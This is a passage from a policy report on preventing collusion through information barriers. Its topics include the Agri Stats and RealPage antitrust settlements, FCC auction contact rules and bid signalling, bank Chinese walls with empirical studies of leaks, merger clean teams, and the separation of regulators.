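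The Justice Department argues that the terms achieve all or nearly all of what it could have won at trial, without the delay and risk. *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Minnesota federal court gave the settlement final approval in September 2026. That approval is limited support for the terms, because judges need only find that such a settlement falls within the reaches of the public interest, not that it is the best remedy or that it will work. Earlier that month, another judge found value in the changes to Agri Stats' conduct when he approved a separate settlement that paid chicken consumers no cash, according to *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (Vickers, 2026).

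### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. It estimates that it controls at least 80% of the market for such software. According to the complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the company collected private data from competing landlords every night, including the rents tenants paid after discounts, the dates their leases ended and how many people had applied for each building. An algorithm combined the data and sent each landlord a price, without landlords having to see each other's figures.

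That makes a barrier harder to design here than in Agri Stats. A rule against showing firms their rivals' data would have changed little, since the data affected rents even though no one read the data. The settlement therefore separates using data at runtime, when the software computes a price for a particular building, from using it in training, when the software learns general patterns from many buildings, such as how likely tenants are to renew a lease.

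At runtime, RealPage may not use other owners' non-public data, with narrow exceptions. It may train on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common length of a lease and that only about 7% run longer, so the settlement treats records that are at least 16 months old as free of active leases.

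The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) allows only one of the three existing models to train on rents from other owners, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. It also prohibits the existing models from detecting geographic effects below the state level, and future models trained on such data from detecting any below the national level. Without these geographic limits, a model could learn how one city's renters respond to high rents and apply that to every competing building there.

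As an exception for new buildings, RealPage may borrow data from another owner in a different metropolitan area if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing buildings in one area, because that would also align their prices.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) objects that a landlord can still type in what it has learned about its competitors, and that the software can use those entries to price that landlord's apartments. The institute thought RealPage could also train its models on the entries, but the proposed judgment forbids that, as well as passing one owner's entries to another. The objection about pricing is correct, because the definition of the data RealPage may not use at runtime, when the software sets prices, explicitly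 excludes what landlords enter themselves. The Justice Department's claim that prices will rest solely on an owner's own non-public data and on public data is therefore too strong, since landlords who swap figures by phone could still enter them into the software.

The institute also finds the wording ambiguous. The runtime ban covers data from "unaffiliated" properties, which have a different owner from the property being priced. This could include every rival building, or only those that don't use RealPage's software. The looser reading would let the software keep using every customer's current rents to advise all the others. The stricter reading fits the Justice Department's explanation much better, and the institute thinks it is probably right. But it points out that the government spent years fighting over terms it had considered clear in its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster.

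The institute also objects that a common pricing rule could raise rents without any private data changing hands. RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, and each could safely adopt 10% because it would expect the others to do something similar. The settlement restricts some features that could push rents up together, by requiring that landlords be free to reject a recommendation and that any limit on how fast a price can rise apply equally to how fast it can fall. Neither rule stops the software from recommending high rents to everyone. A barrier to information cannot fix this because the landlords don't need to share any, just as pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

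The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The Justice Department answered eight public comments and made no changes to the settlement (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). RealPage denies any wrongdoing, and its lawyer welcomed the settlement as a blessing of "RealPage's prior and planned product changes" (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). The judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Monitors will check compliance with this judgment and the one against Agri Stats.

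Later in the same case, in July, the Justice Department (2026) filed a proposed judgment against the landlord Willow Bridge. It adds that requiring a paid subscription does not alone make information non-public. That is sensible for an ordinary rental listing service, but it could also let a feed count as public when it is so expensive that only landlords would buy it. A designer should therefore still check who subscribes.

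### The rules a US designer can rely on

Until recently, US firms could follow a rough formula. Guidance for health care from 1996, which the agencies later extended to other industries, described "safety zones" for exchanges of prices and wages. The two settlements now offer the closest thing to a replacement, but their terms differ widely:

| | 1996 safety zone, now withdrawn | Agri Stats | RealPage |
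|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest firms behind a figure | Five | Three, for the main statistics | Landlords may not see rivals' figures, even combined |
| Largest firm's share | 25% | 70% | Not relevant |
| Age | Over three months | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | 12 months, for training only |
| Permitted detail | Nothing that identifies a firm's prices or pay | Averages for the industry or a quartile | Geographic effects no finer than a state |
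| Access for buyers | Not required | Required for most reports | Not required |

The Justice Department withdrew the health care guidance in February 2023, saying that data algorithms had changed the competitive value of information. In December 2024, it and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, but Danks and colleagues wrote in July that the guidance had not yet appeared. They doubt it will contain many specific numbers, because days after asking for comments, the Justice Department told a court that information exchanges need to be judged case by case.

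Without a formula, firms may give up useful exchanges of information because they can't tell which ones are legal. They may also mistakenly treat the Agri Stats numbers as a general standard. Those numbers came from a negotiation about particular meat markets, and the three-processor rule applies alongside a complete ban on sales reports.

Some states have added laws on pricing software. California passed one in October 2025 that forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. New York's law, from the same month, applies only to residential landlords but is stricter. It bars them from setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners. It covers past as well as current rents, so complying with the federal judgment's 12-month rule may not protect a landlord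 in New York. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025 on free-speech grounds.

### When changing the flow of information raises prices

Opening information to buyers might correct a one-sided exchange. Denmark's competition authority tried this in 1993 in the market for ready-mixed concrete, where producers had been giving customers individual, confidential discounts. It began to publish the prices each firm actually charged for certain grades in three regions, hoping that buyers would use them to bargain.

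Within a year, prices rose by 15 to 20%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They concluded that publication had weakened competition by letting each producer see when a rival gave a discount.

The Danish result is a reason for caution about the Agri Stats remedy, which also relies on giving buyers access. But Denmark published recent prices for individual firms, while Agri Stats can sell buyers only older, combined figures on production, costs and labour. Its subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep selling price reports because they are less detailed and buyers could already get them. It can add a product category to those reports only if customers other than meat processors request it and the category includes at least five processors, none with more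 than 50% of sales. Giving buyers access is safest when the information would be fairly harmless even if only sellers had it.

Removing information can also backfire. Large petrol retailers in Australia shared their prices in near real time through a company called Informed Sources. The competition regulator sued, and under the settlement Coles Express gave up its access, the other retailers kept theirs, and consumers gained access to the data. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that margins rose after the settlement.

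One plausible reason is that a retailer without live data can't track every price cut, so it changes its prices less often and stops matching its rivals' cuts. Its rivals, who can still see its prices, then have less reason to cut theirs. The study compares sharing among all the large retailers with sharing among all but one, so it doesn't show that the original exchange was good for drivers. It does mean that a designer shouldn't cut off a single firm and assume that competition will improve a little. The barrier should cover every major participant, or someone should check margins soon after it starts.

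A barrier that prevents collusion can also block useful information. A processor that learns it uses more feed than others can cut its costs. The Justice Department accepts that information can help inefficient firms catch up, though it adds that easy copying may discourage efficient ones from innovating. Small firms probably lose most from a strict barrier, because a company with one plant, unlike one with forty, has no other plants of its own to compare it with. RealPage's exception for new buildings and the averages Agri Stats can still report are both attempts to keep some of these benefits.

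### What clean rooms and secure computation can guarantee

Firms sometimes have a good reason to combine data they shouldn't show each other. Two rivals planning a merger, for example, need to estimate the savings before it goes through, but they must keep competing until then, and the deal may collapse. They can use a clean team, a small group of outside advisers or staff with no role in pricing or sales. The team examines both firms' data and passes on only an approved summary. This works as long as the members keep the data confidential and don't soon move to jobs where they could use what they remember.

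A data clean room replaces the team with software. Each firm uploads its data, and the system allows only certain calculations and outputs. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in *Data Clean Rooms* (2024) that these services don't protect privacy automatically and that the protection depends on how the firms configure them. If the firms can change the permitted calculations whenever they both agree, the room offers little protection against collusion, because firms that are colluding both want the information to pass.

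Secure multiparty computation goes further and removes the need for anyone to see the raw data. Suppose firms A, B and C want to know their total sales, and sell 120, 80 and 100 units. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 50 | −30 | 100 | 120 |
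| From B | 10 | 45 | 25 | 80 |
| From C | 60 | 70 | −30 | 100 |
| Sum announced | 120 | 85 | 95 | 300 |

Each firm adds up the parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to the correct total of 300, though no firm has seen another's figure. Real systems draw the parts from a much larger range, so that a single part reveals nothing about a firm's figure.

The method also works outside the laboratory. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes how Danish farmers used it to trade the right to grow sugar beet. Their bids would have revealed their finances to Danisco, the only company that bought their beet, so three parties ran the auction jointly without any of them seeing a bid.

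The guarantee covers only the inputs, so once the total of 300 is released, A and B can pool their figures and work out that C sold 100. If only two firms take part, each can work out the other's figure from the total. The protocol also can't ensure that the firms enter true figures unless someone audits those figures first.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to the result, can hide individual firms, but it suits large groups better than small ones. If one of three firms raises its price by 0.6, the average rises by 0.2, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change. Among a hundred firms, the same increase raises the average by only 0.006. Reporting weekly weakens this protection, because readers can average out the noise. Over a year of steady prices, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of about seven.

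Keeping the data secret does not make the result harmless either. If landlords ran RealPage's old calculation under perfect encryption, neither the company nor any landlord would see a rival's lease, but the software could still recommend the same rents. A designer should therefore first decide whether to approve the output, by asking what the firms could do with it if it came from an ordinary report, and only then choose the technology that protects the underlying data.

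## Rules on contact and signalling between rivals

Limits on what a data company may publish achieve little if its customers can phone each other. A contact rule sets out who may not talk to each other, when, and about what. It also sets out what people must do if they receive a forbidden message.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions licences to use radio frequencies, has had a rule on contact between rival bidders since the 1990s. Auction 113 used the current version, section 1.2105(c) of its regulations. Bidding closed in June 2026, and seven bidders won 200 licences for about $3.57 billion (FCC, 2026).

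### A contact rule, clause by clause

The rule covers every "applicant", which the FCC's auction procedures define broadly. The term includes the company that applies, whoever controls it, its officers and directors, and anyone with a stake of at least 10%, such as a fund manager. A narrower definition would let two bidders coordinate through a shared investor. If one person is an officer of two applicants, FCC staff presume that each applicant has learned the other's bids.

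A company becomes an applicant at the filing deadline and remains one whatever happens to its application. The FCC's *Status of Applications to Participate in Auction 113* (2026) listed 14 of the 19 applications as incomplete in March. A company that never corrected its application could not bid, but it still had to follow the rules on communicating with rivals.

The rule also bars applicants from discussing bids with AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon, the three nationwide providers, even if that provider has not applied. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes an earlier version that covered only bidders who had applied for the same markets. The current version applies regardless of where applicants want licences. This is an improvement because bidders who divide the country between them may have no market in common.

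The ban lasted from 11 February 2026, the application deadline, to 13 July, when the winners' down payments were due. That was five months, though bidding took only three weeks. In 2022 and 2024, the FCC took action against companies in two subsidy auctions with a similar rule because they had discussed their winning bids before the ban ended. The ban does not cover talks before the application deadline, but the FCC separately prohibits joint bidding arrangements, and antitrust law applies throughout.

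Applicants in FCC licence auctions may not reveal bids or bidding strategies to each other, including plans for how the market will look after the auction. The ban applies only if the message also relates to the licences on sale, so rivals can continue their other business with each other. A company may say that it has applied, but not which areas it chose, how much it bid or whether it is still bidding. The ban also covers hints and public statements, and the FCC warns applicants not to use file names that refer to particular licences.

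The boundary is hard to draw in advance. Verizon asked the FCC to confirm that companies could safely negotiate over other frequency bands. The FCC saw no benefit in clarifying further and replied that the critical question is what a discussion conveys. A cautious lawyer might respond by postponing a legitimate deal until July. Securities law may also require listed companies to tell investors something the FCC wants kept secret. The FCC urges them to consult its staff before disclosing it.

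Some joint bids are legitimate, for example when small companies could not afford a licence alone. The FCC lets small businesses form a consortium and apply as a single bidder. Separate applicants may also keep working under an existing agreement if they disclose it, it does not deal with bids, and it either is purely operational or provides for the transfer of licences. Even a legitimate consortium needs limits on what its members share. The OECD reports that Austria's Cartel Court fined bidders in a consortium who had exchanged more information than their joint project required.

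**Advisers.** An applicant in an FCC auction may tell its lawyer, lender or consultant what it plans to bid, but must make sure that they do not pass this on to another applicant. Two consultants at one firm can advise rival bidders if an internal barrier stops them from sharing bid information, but the barrier does not excuse a leak. The FCC considers it riskier for one person to know two applicants' bids, because no such barrier is possible.

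**Reports and penalties.** Anyone who sends or receives a message that appears to break the rule must report it in writing immediately, and always within five business days. The report goes only to the head of the auctions division, because a public filing could spread the information. In 2024, the FCC sanctioned AT&T for a prohibited communication and for failing to report it on time. The FCC noted that a message can break the rule even if it never reaches the recipient's bidding team. Penalties can include the loss of a bidder's full bid amount and a ban from future auctions.

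The duty to report an approach from a rival is probably the most useful clause to copy. A bidder who approaches a rival has to consider that the rival would break the rule by staying silent. How much this deters such approaches is unknown, because the FCC's cases include only the violations that were discovered.

### Signals inside the bids

Bidders in an FCC auction found a way to communicate through the auction itself, even though a ban on communication was already in force. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC sold 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 markets, over many rounds of bidding. Bidders could bid any whole-dollar amount above a minimum, and after each round everyone could see who had bid how much on which licence.

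*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. McLeod also held the highest bids in the Iowa markets of Waterloo and Marshalltown.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod: $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest: $875,000 | USWest: $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod: $345,000 | |
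| 62 | McLeod: $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest: $1,059,000 | | USWest: $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod: $69,000 |

McLeod could tell from the last three digits of USWest's Iowa bids why USWest was bidding against it there. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to regain Waterloo. It gave up on Rochester after USWest bid against it this way a second time.

Cramton and Schwartz call this tacit collusion because it works like the threats that keep prices high in a market with few sellers. But a bid that spells out a market number is also a message, and the FCC took that view in 1997 when it found that another bidder, Mercury, had broken the contact rule by using its bids to invite others to cooperate.

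Bidders could retaliate without using a code. When NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave had to raise its Harrisburg bid by $256,000 to regain the lead, and NorthCoast won Canton in the next round.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for similar behaviour and confirmed 37 episodes. In 19 of them, the retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted within five rounds of retaliating. The success rate was almost the same with codes (12 of 23 episodes) as without (7 of 14). The retaliation may therefore have mattered more than the codes, though the numbers are small and episodes without a code were harder to identify.

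The cost of retaliatory bidding is uncertain. Cramton and Schwartz compared the prices of licences won through retaliation with the prices their statistical model predicted. They estimated a loss of between $12.3 million and $17.5 million, less than 1% of the more than $2 billion the auction raised. This probably understates the damage, because bidders retaliate where a rival is already pushing up the price, and the threat of retaliation may keep rivals from bidding on other licences.

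Cramton and Schwartz found that the six bidders who signalled regularly won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. After adjusting for differences between markets, these bidders paid about $3.06 per resident for licences open to everyone, 31% less than the $4.41 others paid. For licences reserved for smaller companies, they paid $1.23, 16% less than the $1.47 others paid. (The paper gives the gaps as 36% and 18% because it divides them by the average of the two prices.) The six may have paid less partly because they were better at bidding in other ways, and Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge that their evidence of signalling is circumstantial. The loss could therefore be anywhere from trivial to several hundred million dollars.

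### Preset amounts and hidden names

The FCC responded by requiring bidders, from Auction 16 onwards, to choose from a menu of preset amounts, usually nine. This stopped them from naming a market in the digits of a single bid. Three bids from a menu of nine could still encode any of 493 markets, since 9³ is 729, but the bidder would often have to offer far more than the minimum. The FCC also limited the number of bids bidders could withdraw, because some had sent a threatening bid and then taken it back.

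Bidders could still retaliate without a code. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led for 55 rounds, and also took back the lead in Hawaii. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. Bajari and Yeo point out that T-Mobile's bid on Columbia was its only one there in the whole auction.

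A bidder can retaliate this way only if it knows who outbid it and which licences that rival wants. In 2008, the FCC began hiding bidders' names until the end of the auction. Auction 113 gave bidders even fewer ways to signal. The system announced a price for each licence, and bidders indicated only whether they still wanted it. After each round, they could see how many bidders wanted each licence, but not who those bidders were.

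Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held under different rules, looking for bids far above the minimum, retaliatory bids and ordinary competitive bids. They concluded that the rule changes limited tacit collusion. They admit the evidence is modest, because the licences and the mobile phone industry also changed between the auctions. A comparison of so few auctions also cannot easily separate the effect of preset bid amounts from that of hiding bidders' names.

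Hiding names has drawbacks for honest bidders. MetroPCS, a smaller phone company, argued that small firms need to know who else is bidding so they can reassure their lenders that a licence is worth the price. Peter Cramton, who had helped expose the signalling, argued in a letter on AT&T's behalf that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. As a compromise, Alltel suggested that the FCC publish changes in how much each bidder was still eligible to buy. That would have restored some of the information a bidder needs to identify a rival.

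For Auction 113, a commenter named Ravnitzky argued that the number of bidders in small markets could reveal their strategies, and proposed that the FCC publish it later. Verizon objected that this would complicate the bidding, and the FCC agreed. The FCC also said that Ravnitzky had no evidence that its procedures had helped bidders collude in the past. The lack of evidence is a weak reason by itself, because anonymity is meant to make collusion less visible to rivals and doesn't help anyone else detect it. But the FCC publishes all the bids after an auction closes, so researchers can test them for suspicious patterns.

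### Open and sealed auctions

Auction formats differ in how much bidders can tell one another and how quickly they can retaliate:

| Format | Signals during the auction | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Open, any amount, names visible | Detailed messages in the digits | In the next round, against a known rival |
| Open, preset amounts, names visible | Mostly through the choice of licence | In the next round, against a known rival |
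| Open, one price per round, names hidden | Only through staying in or dropping out | In the next round, but the bidder has to guess whom it will hurt |
| Sealed, one round | None | Only in a later auction |

Paul Klemperer, an auction theorist whose work Idowu and colleagues summarise, considers open ascending auctions especially vulnerable to collusion. In a sealed auction, by contrast, a cartel member can break the agreement and win before the others notice.

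An open auction can also lead bidders to hold back without any signal. Cramton and Schwartz discuss two bidders and two identical licences, which both sell at the price where demand falls to two. Each bidder values a second licence as much as the first, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. For example, a bidder that values each licence at 60 sees its rival asking for only one. If the bidder also settles for one, at a price near zero, it earns about 60. If it holds out for both, there is a 60% chance that the rival's value is below 60, in which case the rival drops out at an average price of 30 and the bidder earns an average of 30 on each licence. Holding out therefore earns an expected profit of only 36, so the bidder settles for one.

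The same reasoning holds for any value below 100. Each bidder therefore knows that if it asks for only one licence, the other will too, so both do this at the start. The seller gets almost nothing. With sealed bids, this can still happen, but both bidders could also offer the full value for both licences. A contact rule cannot prevent bidders from holding back like this, but a minimum price limits the seller's loss.

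Sealed bidding is not always the right choice. Open rounds help bidders learn what a licence is worth, which is particularly useful when they want several that work well together. T-Mobile supported the format of Auction 113 partly for this reason. Sealed bids also do not stop rivals from talking privately, as the fuel truck owners in Idaho showed.

### Certificates of independent bidding

Certificates of independent bid determination, like the one the Forest Service required, cost a buyer very little, but there is little evidence that they prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues explain why a certificate might help but do not measure its effect. Signing one did not deter Bird in Idaho, but his case cannot show how many other bidders decided against calling a rival because they would have to sign. A buyer with many similar contracts could learn more by requiring the certificate for a random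 half of them and comparing the bids.

A certificate that requires bidders to swear they have had no contact with any competitor can discourage legitimate joint bids. Two builders who need each other's equipment for a large project would have to either sign falsely or not bid. The buyer can avoid this by asking bidders to list any contacts and explain their purpose, much as the FCC asks applicants to disclose their agreements. The buyer then has to read the explanations and consider whether each company could have bid alone. The FCC also warns applicants that their certification will not outweigh specific evidence of a prohibited communication, and a buyer who sees suspicious bids should not be reassured by the paperwork either.

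### Trade-association meetings

Competitors often have good reasons to meet, such as discussing a proposed regulation. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines generally treat public policy and the overall state of an industry as safe subjects, according to Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024).

The law firm advises companies to put the purpose of their cooperation in writing, prepare an agenda and minutes for every meeting, and list the employees who will see any information they exchange. If someone brings up future prices, the others should object openly. If the discussion continues, they should leave and have the minutes record their objection and departure. This protects them from the presumption in EU law that they will use what they heard. But the competition authority may never hear about the incident. An association could add a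 version of the FCC's five-day rule that requires members to report such incidents to an outside lawyer.

Associations need to take the same care with their own publications. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that an association breaks competition law if it issues recommendations to coordinate its members' conduct. Croatia's competition authority has written guidance for beekeepers' associations, and is investigating whether telecommunications companies used an association to coordinate inflation-linked price clauses. The RealPage settlement restricts discussion of prices at the software company's user meetings.

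Meeting rules are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much they change behaviour. Brazil's competition authority told the OECD that exchanges which begin in person often continue remotely, where no one takes minutes. In Fonseca and Normann's laboratory experiment, groups that had been able to chat kept colluding after they lost access to it, so a single unsupervised conversation between rivals may undo the effect of years of controlled meetings.

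Vague rules can deter useful meetings, just as they deter useful exchanges of data. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, warns that without clear guidance even well-intentioned companies may break the law. A specific agenda rule helps because staff can learn from it what they may and may not discuss.

### Public announcements of future prices

Companies can also signal to rivals in public. In the Container Shipping case, the European Commission was concerned that shipping companies were announcing future price increases to coordinate them. It closed the case in 2016 by accepting commitments, which are binding promises that settle a case without a ruling on whether anyone broke the law. As Idowu and colleagues describe, the companies paid no fines but had to stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

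Non-binding announcements let a company test, with little risk, whether rivals will follow a price increase. Suppose a shipping company announces that it will charge $200 more per container next month. It can go ahead if its rivals announce similar increases, or withdraw the increase before losing any customers if they don't. A company that has to honour its announcement takes a greater risk, because customers can hold it to the figure while rivals undercut it.

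Idowu and colleagues report the commitments but not whether they lowered freight rates. A simple comparison of rates before and after 2016 would not settle the question, because freight rates also depend on fuel costs, spare capacity and world trade.

The main argument against limiting announcements is that customers use them too. An exporter who knows next month's freight rate can quote a price to its own buyers. The Commission's guidelines allow for this by taking into account whether an announcement has a legitimate purpose, such as informing consumers. A ban limited to non-binding announcements preserves most of this benefit, since a price that the company can withdraw at any time is little use for planning.

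Statements to investors are harder to restrict because shareholders have a legitimate interest in whether a company plans to expand. Competitors are interested too, as remarks by the head of Sanderson Farms about chicken supply showed. A company can reduce the risk of signalling to rivals by describing its own decisions without saying what it would do if rivals acted similarly. Authorities can use text analysis to look for such conditional statements, but they must still judge whether a remark was meant for shareholders or for competitors.

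## Barriers inside one organisation and between public bodies

A bank's departments have to keep working together, so a barrier between them can block only certain information. For example, when a company asks its bank to finance a takeover, the lending staff learn of the deal before it is public. If they told the bank's traders, the traders could buy the target company's shares and profit at the expense of whoever sold to them.

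### How a bank separates bankers from traders

In the United States, section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to write down and enforce procedures against the misuse of material non-public information, meaning confidential facts that would move the price of a security. The procedures must be "reasonably designed" for the firm's business, but the law does not prescribe specific ones, according to a note on JD Supra. FINRA's early guidance, the *NASD/NYSE Joint Memo on Chinese Wall Policies and Procedures* (1991), set out the minimum elements of a barrier. According to Hilder Law's *Requirements Under the Insider Trading & Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988*, these include reviews of trading by employees and the firm itself, and a compliance department that supervises communication between departments.

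*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) explains that a bank in the EU may trade a borrower's shares while its lending staff hold inside information, provided that effective arrangements keep the information from the traders.

The *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers* (2012) describes how such barriers work at 19 brokerage firms that examiners from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) visited. Firms divide their staff into a private side, which routinely handles confidential information, and a public side, which includes the traders. The two sides normally report to different managers, and the private side works behind key-card doors. A summary of the report by the law firm Proskauer describes systems that open a deal's files only to approved members of the deal team, block remote log-ins and prevent copying to removable drives. According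 to the SEC, firms often also track which employees have opened confidential files.

A compliance office called the control room tracks who knows what. Bankers report a deal to it, and it decides whether the information is important enough to put the company involved on a list. The watch list is secret, so traders carry on as before while the control room checks their trades in that company's securities. Staff bound by the restricted list can see it, and must stop or limit their trading and research on the companies named. The watch list usually comes first, because traders would realise something was about to happen if a company were restricted before its deal was public.

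Sometimes the bankers need help from the public side, for example from an analyst who knows the target's industry. A banker asks the control room for permission to bring the analyst across the barrier. If the control room agrees, it records her name, the time and the reason, and tells her which securities she may not trade or write about until the information is public or out of date. The control room can use this record to check whether she or her colleagues traded suspiciously after she crossed. Some of the firms in the 2012 review did not check for suspicious trading after giving traders confidential information.

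The examiners also found gaps that a crossing procedure does not cover. Some private-side offices had glass walls, and staff on the two sides talked informally so often that firms thought it impractical to record every conversation. Some firms waited for a formal mandate before listing a company, although their bankers already knew about the deal. Senior executives "above the wall" received confidential information without any record, and many also managed traders.

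A firm can also fail at the first step, setting access rights. The National Law Review reports that the SEC alleged "virtually all employees" of the broker-dealer Virtu Americas and its affiliates could see confidential information about customers' trades. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*, a court entered a consent judgment against Virtu Americas in December 2025. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

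### Looking for leaks in the trades

Researchers cannot listen to conversations inside a bank, so they look for signs of leaked information in its trades. Haselmann and colleagues had trading records for every bank with a German licence from 2012 to 2017, matched to the central bank's register of loans. They examined about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and mergers. For each event, they compared trading by banks that had a lending relationship with the company to trading by banks that did not. They also compared each bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies in the same industry.

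A bank that guessed would trade in the right direction both before and after an event 25% of the time, and the banks did so 25.7% of the time on average. For unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%, a lending relationship raised the chance by 6.2 percentage points. Banks with such a relationship started building these positions up to four weeks before the news.

They also earned about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading another company's. A connected bank had eleven such borrowers on average, so its extra earnings came to about €4.4 million a quarter.

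Two tests count against the explanation that banks trade their borrowers' shares well simply because they lend to companies they understand. First, the advantage appeared only during the lending relationship, although expertise should outlast a loan. Second, before a borrower announced something jointly with another company, such as a joint venture, the borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction. The bank had no such advantage before that company's other news.

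It is less clear how the information reached the traders, but they may have heard it directly from the lending staff. Connected banks built their positions through many small trades, and the effect disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German regulator disclosed involved price changes above that level, so the traders may have been avoiding attention.

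Haselmann and colleagues suspect that information also leaks through risk management, because regulation requires a bank's risk managers to look at lending and trading together. Suppose the traders have bet against a borrower's shares, and the lending staff learn that the borrower is about to receive a takeover offer. If the risk managers tell the traders to reduce the bet, the traders may guess why. Banks were more likely to unwind such positions before good news about a borrower, though a direct leak could also explain this. Stricter access rights for traders would not stop them from guessing. A bank could disguise the reason by changing limits on a fixed schedule or for a whole industry at once, but it would then react more slowly to real risks.

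Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used trading data from individual brokers and found little evidence that an investment bank's clients profited from leaks about its work on takeovers, share issues and loans. This is compatible with the German result, since a bank can keep information from its clients and still use it for its own trading.

The findings of Lee, Nathan and Wang are harder to reconcile with it. They studied banking conglomerates and concluded that regulation was remarkably good at controlling the flow of information between affiliated firms, in both crises and normal times. Placing traders in a separate company may not explain the difference, because Germany required banks with very large trading businesses to do this from July 2016, and the evidence of leaks there was similar before and after the law. However, the law was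 a weak test of separation because it had many exemptions and left risk management centralised.

The result can also depend on which securities researchers examine. In *Informed Trading by Advisor Banks*, Lowry, Rossi and Zhu (2019) found that banks advising on mergers traded their clients' options before the announcement but found no similar trading in the clients' shares, so a control room that checked only shares would have missed it.

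Information can also leak between banks, where an internal barrier has little effect. Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Communication among Banks*, found that banks with close ties to the target's adviser traded profitably in the target's shares before a takeover became public, while banks with close ties to the acquirer's adviser did not. This trading was associated with a higher price for the target, which benefits its shareholders, so the target's adviser may have had a reason to leak the information.

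An organisation can test its own barrier in a similar way. It needs to know when one unit learned something, what the units on the other side did next, and how similar units with no connection behaved at the same time.

### Clean teams before a merger

Companies that plan to merge can give their confidential data to a clean team instead of exchanging it directly. The team includes outside consultants and lawyers, and sometimes retired employees or finance staff. Each member signs an agreement that lists what they may see and whom they may tell.

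A lawyer checks the team's report before either company sees it. If both companies buy steel, for example, the team might report that buying it together would save about $8 million a year, without revealing either company's discounts. It should not report their combined spending on steel, because each company could subtract its own bill to find the other's.

If the deal fails, the agreement usually requires team members to return or destroy the data and bars employees on the team from pricing and sales jobs for a set period, often six months to a year. This is a good reason to leave sales managers off the team, since they could not go straight back to their own jobs.

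In 2014 the US Justice Department brought a case against two particleboard makers, Flakeboard and SierraPine, over their conduct while it was reviewing Flakeboard's plan to buy SierraPine's mills. During the review, SierraPine closed its mill in Springfield, Oregon, and helped move the mill's customers to Flakeboard. It gave Flakeboard the customers' names and details of what they bought, and Flakeboard passed these to its sales staff. The companies later abandoned the deal, but the mill had already closed. They agreed to pay $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard also gave up $1.15 million in profits. A clean team could have kept the customer information from the sales staff, but it could not have stopped the companies from agreeing to close the mill.

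### Splitting what regulators know

A company may offer an official at its regulator money or a future job to keep quiet about some of what the regulator has learned. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort analysed a case in which two agencies each hold part of this information. Because neither agency knows what the other has found, neither can be sure how much its own silence is worth to the company.

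In a simplified example, agency A has evidence that an electricity company's costs are lower than it claims. If agency B has found nothing, A's silence saves the company $10 million. If B has evidence too, B's report will reduce the company's prices anyway, and A's silence saves only $4 million. The two cases are equally likely, and the company knows which one applies. To keep A honest, the government has to reward it for reporting:

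| | B has found nothing | B has evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company would pay A | $10m | $4m | $7m |
| Reward needed if A knows what B has found | $10m | $4m | $7m |
| Reward needed if A does not know | $10m | $0 | $5m |

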